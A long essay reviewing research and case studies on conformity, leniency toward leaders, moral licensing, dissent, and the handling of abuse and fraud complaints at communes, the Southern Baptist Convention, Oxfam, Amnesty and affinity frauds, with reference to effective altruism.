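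People who don't believe in a norm can keep it alive by enforcing it, even when almost everybody dislikes it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a norm and the vast majority opposed it. Support never spread when everyone could see everyone else. When people could see only their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold in one place and then spread. Links between distant parts of the network unexpectedly made this less likely. By this reasoning, an unpopular norm is more likely to take hold in a shared house or small office than in a large public forum. But the simulated people had far simpler motives than real ones.

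### Bad insiders and bad leaders

In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported that Belgian students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. They called this the black sheep effect. They argued that a bad insider, unlike a bad outsider, threatens the group's good opinion of itself, so members reject the insider. A group that behaved this way would be quick to condemn members who did wrong.

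The evidence on leaders points the other way. *A Double Standard when Group Members Behave Badly* (Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino, 2013) reports five experiments on transgression credit, or leniency towards one's own leader. In the first, 86 students named the football team they supported and its main rival. They then read about a match in which either the captain or an ordinary player of one of these teams swore at the referee and refused to shake hands afterwards, while a teammate stayed calm. They rated how friendly, likeable, warm and approachable each man was, from 1 to 7.

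| Person rated | Kept the rules | Broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain of own team | 5.35 | 4.24 |
| Player in own team | 5.77 | 3.00 |
| Captain of rival team | 5.18 | 2.61 |
| Player in rival team | 5.06 | 2.33 |

Supporters marked their own captain down by about 1.1 points for behaviour that cost an ordinary player 2.8.

The researchers found similar leniency among netball players, and then in groups with no history. They randomly labelled 75 people in India "inductive" or "deductive" thinkers and had them watch an online chat in which somebody cheated on a puzzle by looking up the answer. The computer had picked the leader of the chat at random. On a scale from −50 (punish) to +50 (reward), participants gave a cheating leader of their own group +22.7, a cheating ordinary member +2.4 and a cheating leader of the other group −6.6. In another experiment, football supporters divided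 an imaginary £30,000 bonus between a player and a captain, one of whom had misbehaved. Misbehaving captains got £12,400 on average and misbehaving players £9,194. Supporters were also keener to keep a misbehaving captain in the team than a misbehaving player.

The last experiment, with 160 Americans, varied the captain's motive. Some participants read that the captain had shouted at the referee because a yellow card would cost the team's support staff a bonus, and others that it would cost the captain a bonus. Captains had an advantage over ordinary players only when they seemed to be acting for the team.

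It is not settled where this leniency ends. Randsley de Moura and Abrams (2013), in *Bribery, Blackmail, and the Double Standard for Leader Transgressions*, found the same leniency towards leaders who committed bribery or blackmail, regardless of how serious the offence was or whether it helped the group. Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2014), in *A step too far?*, proposed that leaders lose this leniency when the offence is racist, and their studies supported this. These studies share several authors, many at the University of Kent, and most of the samples were small. Some of the key results were right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance, which often means that a larger study would find a smaller effect. A large replication by an unconnected team would be much more useful than another variation on these experiments.

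The black sheep effect did not appear in a set of six studies with 1,132 people in France and the United States. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans judged American or foreign basketball fans who had started a fight at the Olympics, while French students judged a homophobic person of their own age or an older one. Across the six studies, the difference between judgments of insiders and outsiders was −0.01 standard deviations, effectively zero. Bonetto and colleagues note that many earlier studies had tiny samples, sometimes 28 or 37 people, and that small published studies tend to overestimate effects.

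These new studies tested the same idea but did not exactly replicate the old ones. Some of their groups were probably too loose for anyone to feel let down, since few students feel that another 21-year-old's opinions reflect on them. Biernat, Vescio and Billings (1999), in *Black sheep and expectancy violation*, had white Americans play a game with a black or white partner. They judged white partners more harshly than black ones only after the team had failed, and most clearly when they identified strongly with their racial group. So the effect may need a close group and a member who has visibly damaged it. A tight-knit movement would meet these conditions more often than a crowd of basketball fans.

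The black sheep effect and transgression credit can both be real, because they concern different people. A group can cast out an ordinary member who misbehaves and look better for it. A leader is harder to disown, because members partly base their idea of the group on the leader and can tell themselves that the leader meant well. A group might therefore punish its volunteers strictly and its founders hardly at all. The football ratings support only transgression credit. Supporters were lenient to their captain, but they also rated their own misbehaving player slightly above the rival's, whereas a black sheep effect would have put their player below. The evidence for leniency towards leaders is therefore better than the evidence for harshness towards ordinary members.

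In a movement of donors, someone who makes money in order to give it away seems to act for the group almost by definition. If members give leaders credit for acting on the group's behalf, a large donor should get a lot of it, and should lose it abruptly once members learn that the donor acted selfishly. Weber's theory predicted the same sudden loss, but because the leader had stopped succeeding.

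### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Transgression credit is about how other people judge a wrongdoer, whereas moral licensing is the claim that people who have done something good then feel freer to do something bad. Moral licensing is an appealing explanation for fraud by a philanthropist.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the founding experiments on moral licensing in 2001. In one of them, described in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), participants who had first chosen a black woman for one imaginary job were then more willing to prefer a white man for another than participants who had not had that chance. Other researchers later reported licensing after people bought green products, recalled good deeds or imagined giving to charity. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with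 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the licensed group behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group.

Blanken and colleagues also noticed that published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones. Journals prefer positive results, so many studies that find no effect go unpublished. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. In one, they checked whether small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than big ones and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, which gave −0.05, or no licensing. In the other, they estimated how likely studies that found no effect were to be left out and adjusted the average, which gave 0.18.

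Newer experiments with larger samples gave the idea less support. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hiring study with 932 Americans, following a plan agreed with reviewers in advance. For race the effect was close to zero. For gender it was reversed, and people who had first chosen a woman became less inclined to favour a man, by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations. Štěpán Bahník, one of the reviewers, suggested that people in 2001 may have felt that they chose a black or female applicant despite race or sex, while people today may feel that they choose the applicant because of it and so give themselves less credit. Many Labs 3, an earlier project with many laboratories, had reproduced the 2001 result, but with a smaller effect.

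A single failed replication might reflect an unlucky choice of study, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and gave each to a doctoral student to rerun online, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing. In the reruns, 8% did, 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite, in which one good deed leads to another.

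*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, offers an explanation that could rescue part of the theory. It analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separated those in which somebody could see what the participants did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about 0.51 where participants knew they were being watched and about zero where nobody was watching. On this view, people license themselves because they have earned a good reputation with an audience, which online studies lack. But the 0.51 estimate comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and the range of plausible values goes down to zero. The studies with observers may also have differed from the others in other ways.

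Work from 2026 hasn't settled whether people balance their moral accounts. *The Price of Conscience*, a paper for a conference that August, uses a long-running survey of American households. When religious people drank more, or environmentalists burned more petrol, they also gave more to religious or environmental causes. This fits the idea of moral balancing, but the survey shows only a correlation. People could be giving to make up for the drinking, or drinking because they had given. Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026), in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, still call the evidence mixed.

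None of this supports the claim that Sam Bankman-Fried's giving loosened his morals. The experiments involve small lapses, such as a lower donation or a biased choice between two imaginary candidates, and Rotella and colleagues do not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity. If there is an effect, it probably works through reputation, so charities can help by not giving donors public praise that makes other people less watchful.

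### Who can criticise, and what dissent does

In 2002 Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson showed Australians harsh comments about Australians, for example that they were racist. Participants who were told that the speaker was foreign reacted worse to the same comments than those who were told that the speaker was Australian. Hornsey's later work suggests that this depends more on the critic's perceived motives than on their knowledge. Foreigners who had lived in Australia for years were received little better than those who had not, but critics who seemed to care about the group and want it to improve were received more favorably. Newcomers to a group also met more resistance than long-standing members when they made the same criticism.

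This gives insiders an advantage that they may lose when they leave. Those who stayed see a member who resigns in protest and then writes an article as someone with less reason to care. Hirschman saw the threat of exit as a source of bargaining power, and Hornsey's results suggest that critics who carry out the threat also lose a friendly audience. Insiders may have to keep proving their loyalty before anyone listens to their criticism, so a critic who doesn't want to do that could be right and still be ignored.

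In a theory published in 2008, Dominic Packer argued that which members dissent depends on whether they think a norm is harming the group. If they see no harm, committed members follow the norm because they believe in it, and lukewarm members follow it because that's easier. If they do see harm, committed members object and lukewarm members drift away. This differs from the usual assumption that committed members conform and lukewarm ones dissent. In a short study the next year, students who identified strongly with their group were more willing than others to voice disagreement about problems that affected the group as a whole.

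The theory gives more reason to expect dissent in committed groups than Iannaccone's model does, since in his model people with more to lose keep quiet. Both could be right if commitment includes caring about the group's purpose, which would encourage a member to speak, and depending on the group for a salary, which would discourage it. Packer's students cared about their group but did not depend on it for a living, so his evidence covers only the effect of caring.

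Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the plan, to get the benefits of dissent. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups discussed a problem with a member who honestly disagreed, a member who had been told to disagree, or no dissenter. Honest dissent led the others to produce more and better ideas than any form of role-play did. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side.

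Role-played dissent is still better than none. Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier studies in 1990 and found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than when they simply took an expert's recommendation. This is relevant to EA exercises such as prizes for criticism or "red teams", groups assigned to look for flaws in a plan. These exercises fall somewhere between role-play and honest dissent, because the criticism is solicited but may be sincere.

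### Groupthink

People who write about failures like FTX often blame groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word in 1972, after studying disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that when a close-knit group is under stress and its leader makes his wishes known, members suppress doubts, overrate the group's morality and believe that they all agree.

Janis developed his theory of groupthink by working backwards from fiascos, so he didn't count the many close-knit groups with forceful leaders that have made good decisions. Experiments have given the theory only scattered support. In Matie Flowers's test in 1977, groups whose leader stated a preference early came up with fewer solutions than groups whose leader invited other views, but how close the members were made no difference. Reviews by Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, among others, found little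 evidence that Janis's causes and symptoms occur together. The part about leaders is easy to act on, because a chair can speak last. Calling a particular failure groupthink adds little to an account of it, because the term doesn't distinguish between people who feared a penalty, deferred to an expert or had no doubts at all.

### What happens when the strangers are friends

Asch's participants had never met the people who contradicted them and would not see them again. Franzen and Mader point out that their results do not show whether pressure is stronger among friends or whether friends make dissent easier. Bond and Smith's analysis found that conformity was lower when participants did not identify with the majority's group, and higher when the lines were hard to tell apart. Together, these findings suggest that people would conform more to admired colleagues on a hard question than to strangers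 on an easy one.

Unlike actors with a script, friends can also talk in private before a meeting. A member with doubts can learn that a housemate shares them and arrive with an ally, which sharply reduced errors in Asch's experiments. Whether a close community produces more silence or more alliances probably depends on what people risk by confiding in each other, and no experiment in this tradition measures that.

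The penalties for dissent also differ. A student in Bern risked at most a moment's embarrassment and a few francs. An EA researcher who accuses a funder's friend risks far more, and may not learn the consequences for years. Ethics committees rightly stop psychologists from imposing penalties like these. Experiments also show how people react to a dissenter in a single session, whereas a real critic sees the same colleagues every week, and they may grow used to the criticism or sick of it.

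Random assignment makes experiments trustworthy, but it also removes self-selection, one of the most important facts about a movement. Members chose to join, and some of those who disliked the movement have left. Those who remain may not challenge a norm that a random sample would resist, even if nobody pressures them.

A sense of mission is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Milgram came closest, perhaps without meaning to. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that his participants kept giving shocks because they believed they were helping science, not because they blindly obeyed. When the experimenter told them they had no choice but to continue, they tended to refuse. If Haslam and Reicher are right, people are most likely to do harm when they think the cause is good and the person directing them is serving it. Milgram's participants formed that belief in about an hour,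 while members of a movement may have held theirs for ten years.

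## Evidence from communes, churches, charities and fraud cases

Researchers have to study real groups to learn how people behave after years of sharing a home, a faith or a cause. Most of this evidence was gathered after a scandal, because people rarely investigate a group that seems to be doing well. Communes are an exception, since historians have records of many that lasted and many that collapsed.

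### What kept communes together

A commune is a community whose members live together and share work or property. The American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty communes founded in the United States between 1780 and 1860. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, about a generation. Nine did, including the Shakers and the Oneida Community in New York State. In *Commitment and Social Organization*, Kanter (1968) distinguished three kinds of commitment. She argued that a group builds each kind partly by detaching members from their alternatives and partly by attaching them to the group.

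| Kind of commitment | Detaching members from alternatives | Attaching members to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuance: staying pays better than leaving | Sacrifice, such as celibacy or giving up alcohol | Investment, such as signing over property with no refund |
| Cohesion: members are fond of one another | Renunciation, such as limits on outside contact | Communion, such as shared work, meals and ceremonies |
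| Control: members accept the group's norms | Mortification, such as confession or public criticism | Transcendence, such as awe of a leader or doctrine |

The successful communes used more of these practices than the others did. In 1972, Kirkus Reviews found *Commitment and Community*, the book Kanter wrote from this research, "somewhat rosy". Kanter studied how communes last, but many of the same practices also make it harder to object. A member who has signed over a farm can't afford to leave, and one with no outside friends has nobody to consult.

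Oneida lasted 33 years, which made it a success by Kanter's measure, but a community's survival is weak evidence of good conduct. Its members practised "mutual criticism", in which a person listened while others listed his or her faults. Most of this criticism was of ordinary members, and the founder, John Humphrey Noyes, seems to have faced it less often and in a milder form. Noyes also set up a system of group marriage in which he and other older men had sex with girls in their early teens. He fled to Canada in 1879 when he heard that he might be arrested for statutory rape.

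Other scholars have objected that the 25-year test does not account for why people joined, since a commune that gave its members what they wanted for ten years may not have failed. Kanter also compared dozens of practices across only thirty communes, so some of the differences she found probably arose by chance.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) counted the restrictions and rituals imposed by 83 nineteenth-century American communes in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*. They were testing a theory close to Iannaccone's, that heavy demands help a group by deterring people who would not cooperate. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but heavier demands made no difference among secular communes. An earlier study of 200 communes by Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

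Sosis's explanation is that people treat religious rules as sacred and no evidence can refute them, whereas members of a secular group can ask whether giving up coffee is worth it. EA is largely secular and encourages that kind of question, so by this reasoning heavy demands should bind its members less than they would bind members of a sect. Another possible explanation is that communes that lasted had more time to add rules and left better records of them.

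Religion itself may matter less than these studies suggest. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker followed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they took several characteristics into account. A commune's chance of survival varied with its population, its age and whether it owned its land. Religion might still help indirectly, for example by attracting more members, and modern communes differ from those of the 1840s. But the earlier comparisons may have attributed to religion some of the effects of size and property.

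### How a church diverted complaints

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its churches choose their own pastors, whom the Convention cannot ordain or dismiss. Delegates from the churches meet once a year, and between meetings an Executive Committee with 86 trustees and about 30 staff runs the Convention's affairs. For almost two decades, people whom ministers had abused wrote to the committee, phoned it and came to its meetings. Guidepost Solutions' *Report of the Independent Investigation* (2022) describes what happened to their complaints.

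Guidepost, an investigations firm, conducted about 330 interviews, including 175 with current and former trustees, and gathered five terabytes of data. It also surveyed the committee's staff anonymously, and 96% replied. After weeks of argument, the trustees agreed to waive attorney-client privilege. Without the waiver, the investigators would have missed much of what happened, because the lawyers had helped to manage the committee's response.

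At the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee, a few senior staff and outside lawyers controlled how reports of abuse were handled, and their main concern was avoiding lawsuits. One lawyer advised staff not to ask for details, in case knowing more created a legal duty to act. People who reported abuse often heard nothing, or were told that the Convention had no power over independent churches. In 2008 the committee rejected a proposed database of offenders for the same reason, although its own lawyers had written a memo explaining how to create one while respecting the churches' independence.

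A staff member had kept a list of accused ministers since 2007. It eventually named 703 people, 409 of whom had apparently belonged to Southern Baptist churches at some point. Senior staff did not tell the trustees about the list, and Guidepost found no sign that anyone had used it to check whether the accused were still working in churches. When Guidepost checked, it found nine people who still had some connection to ministry, two of them apparently in Southern Baptist churches.

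Some leaders used the church's mission as a reason to dismiss the complaints. One senior official called the attention to abuse "a satanic scheme to completely distract us from evangelism." The Convention's news service arranged to publish a survivor's account of abuse by a former professor, but the published version made the abuse sound like a consensual affair. Readers then attacked the woman online, and the news service took months to retract the article and apologise.

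The trustees, who met three times a year, were mostly sympathetic when investigators spoke to them, and many hadn't known that survivors had been contacting the committee for years. A small number of staff had decided which facts the people with formal authority would see. In 2021, more than 15,000 delegates came to the annual meeting and voted overwhelmingly for an independent inquiry, so the committee's long inaction is weak evidence of what most Southern Baptists wanted.

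Guidepost's account has gaps. Some staff had used private email, the committee had no comprehensive policy on keeping documents, and lawyers for one former president released two pages from an archive of three boxes. The investigators also waited for survivors to contact them. Their findings are good evidence of how the committee handled complaints but weak evidence of how common abuse was in the churches.

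### The second injury

Survivors told Guidepost that the response of churches and the Convention had harmed them, as well as the abuse itself. Psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd call this institutional betrayal, meaning harm an institution adds to a wrong by failing to prevent it or responding badly to the victim. In a 2013 study they asked 345 women at an American university about unwanted sexual experiences, and whether the university or another institution had, for example, made the experience more likely or made it difficult to report.

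Of the 233 women who had had an unwanted sexual experience, nearly half described at least one such failure. These women reported more anxiety, sexual problems and dissociation (feeling cut off from one's own thoughts or surroundings) than women who described none. Smith and Freyd asked about everything at the same time, so they could not rule out that people in greater distress remember an institution's conduct more harshly. They also had only the women's accounts.

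The idea is still useful for judging complaints procedures. Freyd's earlier work suggested that mistreatment does more damage when it comes from someone the victim depends on, and members of a close movement may depend on its institutions for work and friends. An organisation can therefore do serious harm by handling a complaint badly, even if it had no part in the original offence and the complainant never proves the case.

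### Oxfam and the value of the programme

Charities that work for a cause resemble EA more closely than communes or churches do. They have salaries, donors and professional staff, and many of their employees would accept lower pay to work there. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some staff of Oxfam, a British aid charity, sexually exploited local women. Oxfam investigated in 2011, dismissed four people and let three others, including the country director, resign. The public did not learn how serious the misconduct was until February 2018, when *The Times* obtained the internal report.

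The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, examined more than 7,000 items of evidence. It found that Oxfam had not been "as full and frank" as it should have been with donors or the regulator, and that a wish to protect its reputation and donor relationships had at times influenced what it disclosed. Oxfam had failed to report allegations of child abuse, which later investigations could not substantiate.

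Edwards (2019), in *Oxfam*, describes how managers gave the country director a "phased and dignified exit" without disciplinary proceedings, to avoid disrupting the programme and damaging the charity's reputation, while junior staff accused of similar conduct lost their jobs. This looks like the leniency towards leaders that psychologists found in football supporters, but the cause may have been different. The supporters thought better of their own captain, whereas Oxfam's managers may have thought very badly of the director and still decided that removing him openly would do too much damage. Changing people's opinion of leaders would not prevent that kind of leniency.

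Witnesses in Haiti had reason to be afraid. GBH (2018) reported that three of the men under investigation had threatened a key witness. Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019) reported that somebody leaked sensitive information that could have identified a witness.

The regulator found no evidence of a cover-up. Oxfam's former leaders said they had sent investigators at once and publicised the dismissals. They also pointed out that Oxfam was supplying water to half a million people in Haiti at the time. If a scandal might interrupt that supply, a manager who weighs consequences can easily conclude that discretion is the humane choice. People in EA, who often compare the expected results of their actions, may find this reasoning especially persuasive.

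In Oxfam's case, the calculation left out the damage from being found out and the chance that staff who left quietly would repeat their misconduct elsewhere. Within months of the press reports, Oxfam had lost a tenth of its regular donors and was planning £16 million of savings. Oxfam appointed nine outside experts to an Independent Commission on Sexual Misconduct, Accountability and Culture Change. Its report, *Committing to Change, Protecting People* (2019), concluded that the charity had put its programme goals ahead of the principle of doing no harm.

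### Silence for the cause at Amnesty

Amnesty International commissioned a review of staff wellbeing after two colleagues died by suicide in 2018. One had left a note partly blaming work pressures. A separate inquiry found no evidence that work had played a role in the other death. For the *Amnesty International Staff Wellbeing Review*, Avula, McKay and Galland (2019) sent a survey to all 680 staff of the international secretariat. They received 475 replies and interviewed 75 people, most of them current or former staff.

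They found people who loved their work and tolerated mistreatment partly for that reason. One employee said colleagues wanted justice for how Amnesty had treated them but didn't want to damage its reputation, so many had "remained silent". Many staff did not want to leave, or felt unable to, even when managers bullied them. Staff also widely believed that some managers used the mission to dismiss complaints, on the grounds that people should be grateful to work there.

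In the survey, 49% said they did not feel able to ask questions that challenged the status quo, and 44% said they did. Being unable to voice opinions without fear of retribution was among the top five sources of stress for 15%, from a list of 38. The survey probably gives a fairer picture than the interviews. A committee of Amnesty managers and a union representative suggested the first people to interview, those people suggested others, and some volunteered, so people with grievances were probably overrepresented. The reviewers did not investigate individual accusations, and their survey had no comparison group, so it does not show whether 49% is high for an office of that size.

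Experience at Amnesty helps settle the disagreement between Packer and Iannaccone about whether committed members speak up or keep quiet. Amnesty's staff cared about the organisation and saw that something was wrong, as Packer's theory requires, but some thought complaining would do the cause more harm than keeping quiet. Devotion seems to encourage dissent when members think the problem threatens the mission, and to discourage it when they think publicity would damage it. Leaders can influence which of these members believe, for instance by publishing complaints data themselves so that any single complaint does less damage.

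### Fraud among people who trust one another

In an affinity fraud, the swindler belongs to the victims' group, or pretends to, and the scheme spreads because members vouch for it to one another. The group may be a church, an ethnic community or a profession. Stephen Deason, Shivaram Rajgopal and Gregory Waymire studied 376 Ponzi schemes (frauds that pay earlier investors with later investors' money) that American regulators prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. They found more of these schemes in states whose residents are more trusting, and in settings where the swindler and the victims shared something such as a religion. They could study only detected schemes, so some of this pattern may reflect where regulators looked.

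From 1989 the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, in Pennsylvania, ran an affinity fraud aimed at charities. It told Christian colleges and other non-profits that if they deposited money with it for some months, anonymous benefactors would double it. The benefactors did not exist. Early participants received double their money, out of later deposits, and recommended the scheme to others. By the time it collapsed in 1995, New Era had taken in more than $500 million. The main victims were the charities themselves, whereas at FTX the exchange's depositors lost money.

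Albert Meyer, an accounting teacher at a small Christian college in Michigan, helped to expose the New Era scheme. He had noticed that New Era's tax return showed far too little interest for the sums it was supposed to hold. His college had invested, and his superiors did not welcome his questions, but he sent what he had found to regulators and journalists. Meyer belonged to the religious community that the scheme relied on, but he knew how to read the accounts and did so, while others took the payments as proof that the scheme was sound.

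In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group dominated. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, had the job of looking for fraud, but uncovered 10% and 7%.

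Tips matter more in ordinary workplace fraud, such as false invoices or stolen stock. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports that tips exposed 43% of these cases, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. A typical fraud had run for 12 months by then. The median loss was $104,000 and the average $1,457,000, so a few very large frauds account for much of the money. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also exposed 43% of cases, more than three times the share of the next most common method. Customers supplied 21% of those tips and vendors 11%. A movement that takes reports only from its own members would miss tips from outsiders like these.

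### Safeguards that recur

In each of the three organisations that failed to deal with complaints, either the people with final authority could not see the complaints properly or the process led back to the managers staff feared. Amnesty had an outside hotline, but the company running it sent reports to a representative inside Amnesty, and a manager appointed by the Secretary General heard each formal grievance. Many staff trusted neither channel, and some feared that using them would make things worse. At Oxfam, weak oversight left the trustees unable to identify serious failures in case handling, including poor record-keeping. Complaints therefore need to reach someone outside the management line who can require a response, which an outside hotline alone does not ensure.

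That person also needs power over people who are hard to replace. Amnesty's personnel department sometimes made sound recommendations that managers ignored, especially when "star performers" were involved. Avula and colleagues wanted an outside body to review claims of abuse of power, and wanted senior leaders to commit in advance to accepting the result. In 2020 Oxfam changed its procedures so that staff must at least consider an external investigator when a case involves a senior colleague.

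Control over an inquiry can matter more than the choice of investigator. The Southern Baptist Executive Committee had announced that it would hire Guidepost for a narrower review under its own supervision. The delegates instead put a separate task force in charge, which hired the same firm under a contract that barred the committee from directing the work. Such inquiries are also expensive. According to Baptist Standard's *SBC leaders mistreated abuse survivors for decades*, the committee spent more than $13 million over four years on legal fees and other costs connected with the investigation, and put its headquarters up for sale.

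People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it. Dyck and his colleagues found that 82% of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, which applies mostly to health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Money probably explains part of the gap, though health care differs in other ways. No similar reward exists for reporting a colleague's harassment, so protection from retaliation matters more in those cases.

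Background checks offer limited protection against fraud. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, notes that 88% of the fraudsters in the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners had passed one, since most had no record. Organisations with anti-fraud controls, such as reporting lines and management reviews, had smaller losses and caught fraud sooner, but they may have done well anyway because they were better run.

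There is little evidence that reforms reduce harm. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) reports that Oxfam undertook 100 actions after the inquiry. Independent assessors judged 69 complete, 25 nearly complete and four partly complete, and excluded two. These scores measure whether Oxfam introduced policies and training, not whether abuse fell. A reporting system that people trust should at first produce more complaints, even if abuse is falling.

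### The cases nobody exposes

The accounting firm PBMares (2026) notes that all the frauds in the ACFE survey had been investigated and closed by September 2025. The survey therefore shows how these frauds were discovered, but not how many others went undetected.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later found a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely. If the new auditors caught nearly all the fraud, the share of Andersen's former clients caught is roughly the share that committed fraud. If fraud was equally common at other companies, dividing the share of those companies caught by the share of Andersen's former clients caught gives the usual chance of detection. For example, if 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies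 were caught, the usual chance of detection would be one in three.

Their real estimate was also about a third, which would mean two undetected frauds for every one exposed. The true detection rate would be higher if Andersen's clients were already less honest than others, though the researchers argued that they weren't. If the same rate applied to workplace fraud, tips would have exposed about 14% of all cases, not 43%.

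Abuse can stay hidden for decades. For a 2004 study by researchers at John Jay College in New York, Catholic dioceses in the United States searched their files for every priest accused of abusing a child since 1950. The researchers counted 4,392, about 4% of the priests who had served in that period. Most of the abuse had happened long before 1992, but two-thirds of the allegations reached the Church only after that year, so the same count in 1990 would have made the problem look far smaller.

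The organisations with well-documented scandals may have kept better records than others. Someone at the Southern Baptist headquarters had kept a list, Oxfam had written an internal report that could leak, and Amnesty had commissioned its own review. In December 2017, two months before the Haiti story broke, the Charity Commission praised Oxfam for publishing data on allegations of abuse against its staff, and saw no sign that its staff faced greater risks than those of similar organisations. Groups that keep no records and persuade complainants to stay silent would be missing from this section.

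Studying only scandals can also make a common trait look like a cause. Oxfam and Amnesty had devoted staff and admired leaders, but so do many charities with no known scandal. To show that devotion increases the risk of misconduct, a researcher would need to compare how often misconduct occurs in more and less devoted charities, using a large sample that includes charities with no known scandal.

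Hindsight makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators read the emails that turned out to be right, but managers received them alongside complaints that were mistaken or impossible to check. In its December 2017 report on Oxfam, the Charity Commission noted that investigations had not substantiated many of the allegations against senior staff in country offices. Some of those allegations may have been true but badly investigated, and others false.

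## Ethnographies and document studies of effective altruism

The inquiries into Oxfam, Amnesty and the Southern Baptists all began after something had gone badly wrong. An ethnographer instead spends time with a group during ordinary weeks, recording what members do and how they explain it, and may notice pressures that never lead to a complaint. Some effective altruists wanted this kind of study. A member argued in *I want an ethnography of EA* that many disagreements in the movement come down to values, or to how real a catastrophe feels, and that debate can't settle these. An observer might notice reasons why people hold a belief besides its being true.

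Few researchers have taken up the idea. The published work is mostly one dissertation, a handful of academic studies and some journalism.

### Joining and leaving

Dan Artus studied the London group for a dissertation, which Milan_Griffes (2019) shared on the EA Forum in *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*. Artus treated ethics as the everyday question of what to do, and looked at how members used data to answer it. One member, Claire, relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she could. She tried to keep emotion out of her decisions, but said that members often used it on purpose, for instance by watching footage of factory farms when they needed motivation. Another member described giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream. Members can evidently enforce a norm on themselves, since nobody else needed to know about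 such a gift.

A volunteer whom Artus calls Sarah left the group because she disliked the person she would become by staying, someone who treated giving as a kind of tax and saw herself as a rescuer. She had not caught the group in an error, and she thanked the members for their time when she left. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice, and it gave the group no reason to change.

Artus was fairly sympathetic. He rejected the common complaint that effective altruists don't see the people they help, and thought that members came to feel for those people after working out where help would do the most good. But he studied only the London community, before the FTX money arrived, and one Forum reader doubted how much of it he had captured.

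*Getting Good* (Levov, 2026) describes being drawn to effective altruism despite resisting it. Levov first heard Peter Singer's drowning-child argument from Zachary Robinson, now CEA's chief executive, at a college near the farm where Levov was working. Afterwards Levov and some friends walked through the farm's garden attacking effective altruism from every angle, and one held up a tomato as proof that the world is mysterious. Levov tried to forget the argument but could not. In October 2025 Levov attended an EA Global conference at a hotel near Times Square and collected a T-shirt printed with the message that the world is awful, that it is better than it was, and that it can be much better.

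Social pressure discouraged Levov from joining, since his friends were all on the other side. Theories of conformity are better at explaining why members keep quiet than why they joined. One writer's experience can't show how common this is, and a conference whose organisers choose the guests is a poor place to find people who have left. Student groups can look ordinary too. 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first meeting of a revived club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, talk of careers and a president struggling with his slides.

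### What newcomers hear and what the core believes

The most detailed critical study, Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), is based on four years of reading what effective altruists posted online. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in Antwerp, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum. She also traced grants and recovered deleted web pages. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another. CEA advises members to consult CEA before they give interviews.

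Gleiberman argues that the movement uses the same words to mean different things to different audiences. To newcomers, "impartiality" means that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door. To core members, it also covers people who will be born in a million years. There could be vastly more of them than people alive today, so preventing human extinction starts to seem more important than providing malaria nets. A person can move from one position to the other without having to learn a new principle.

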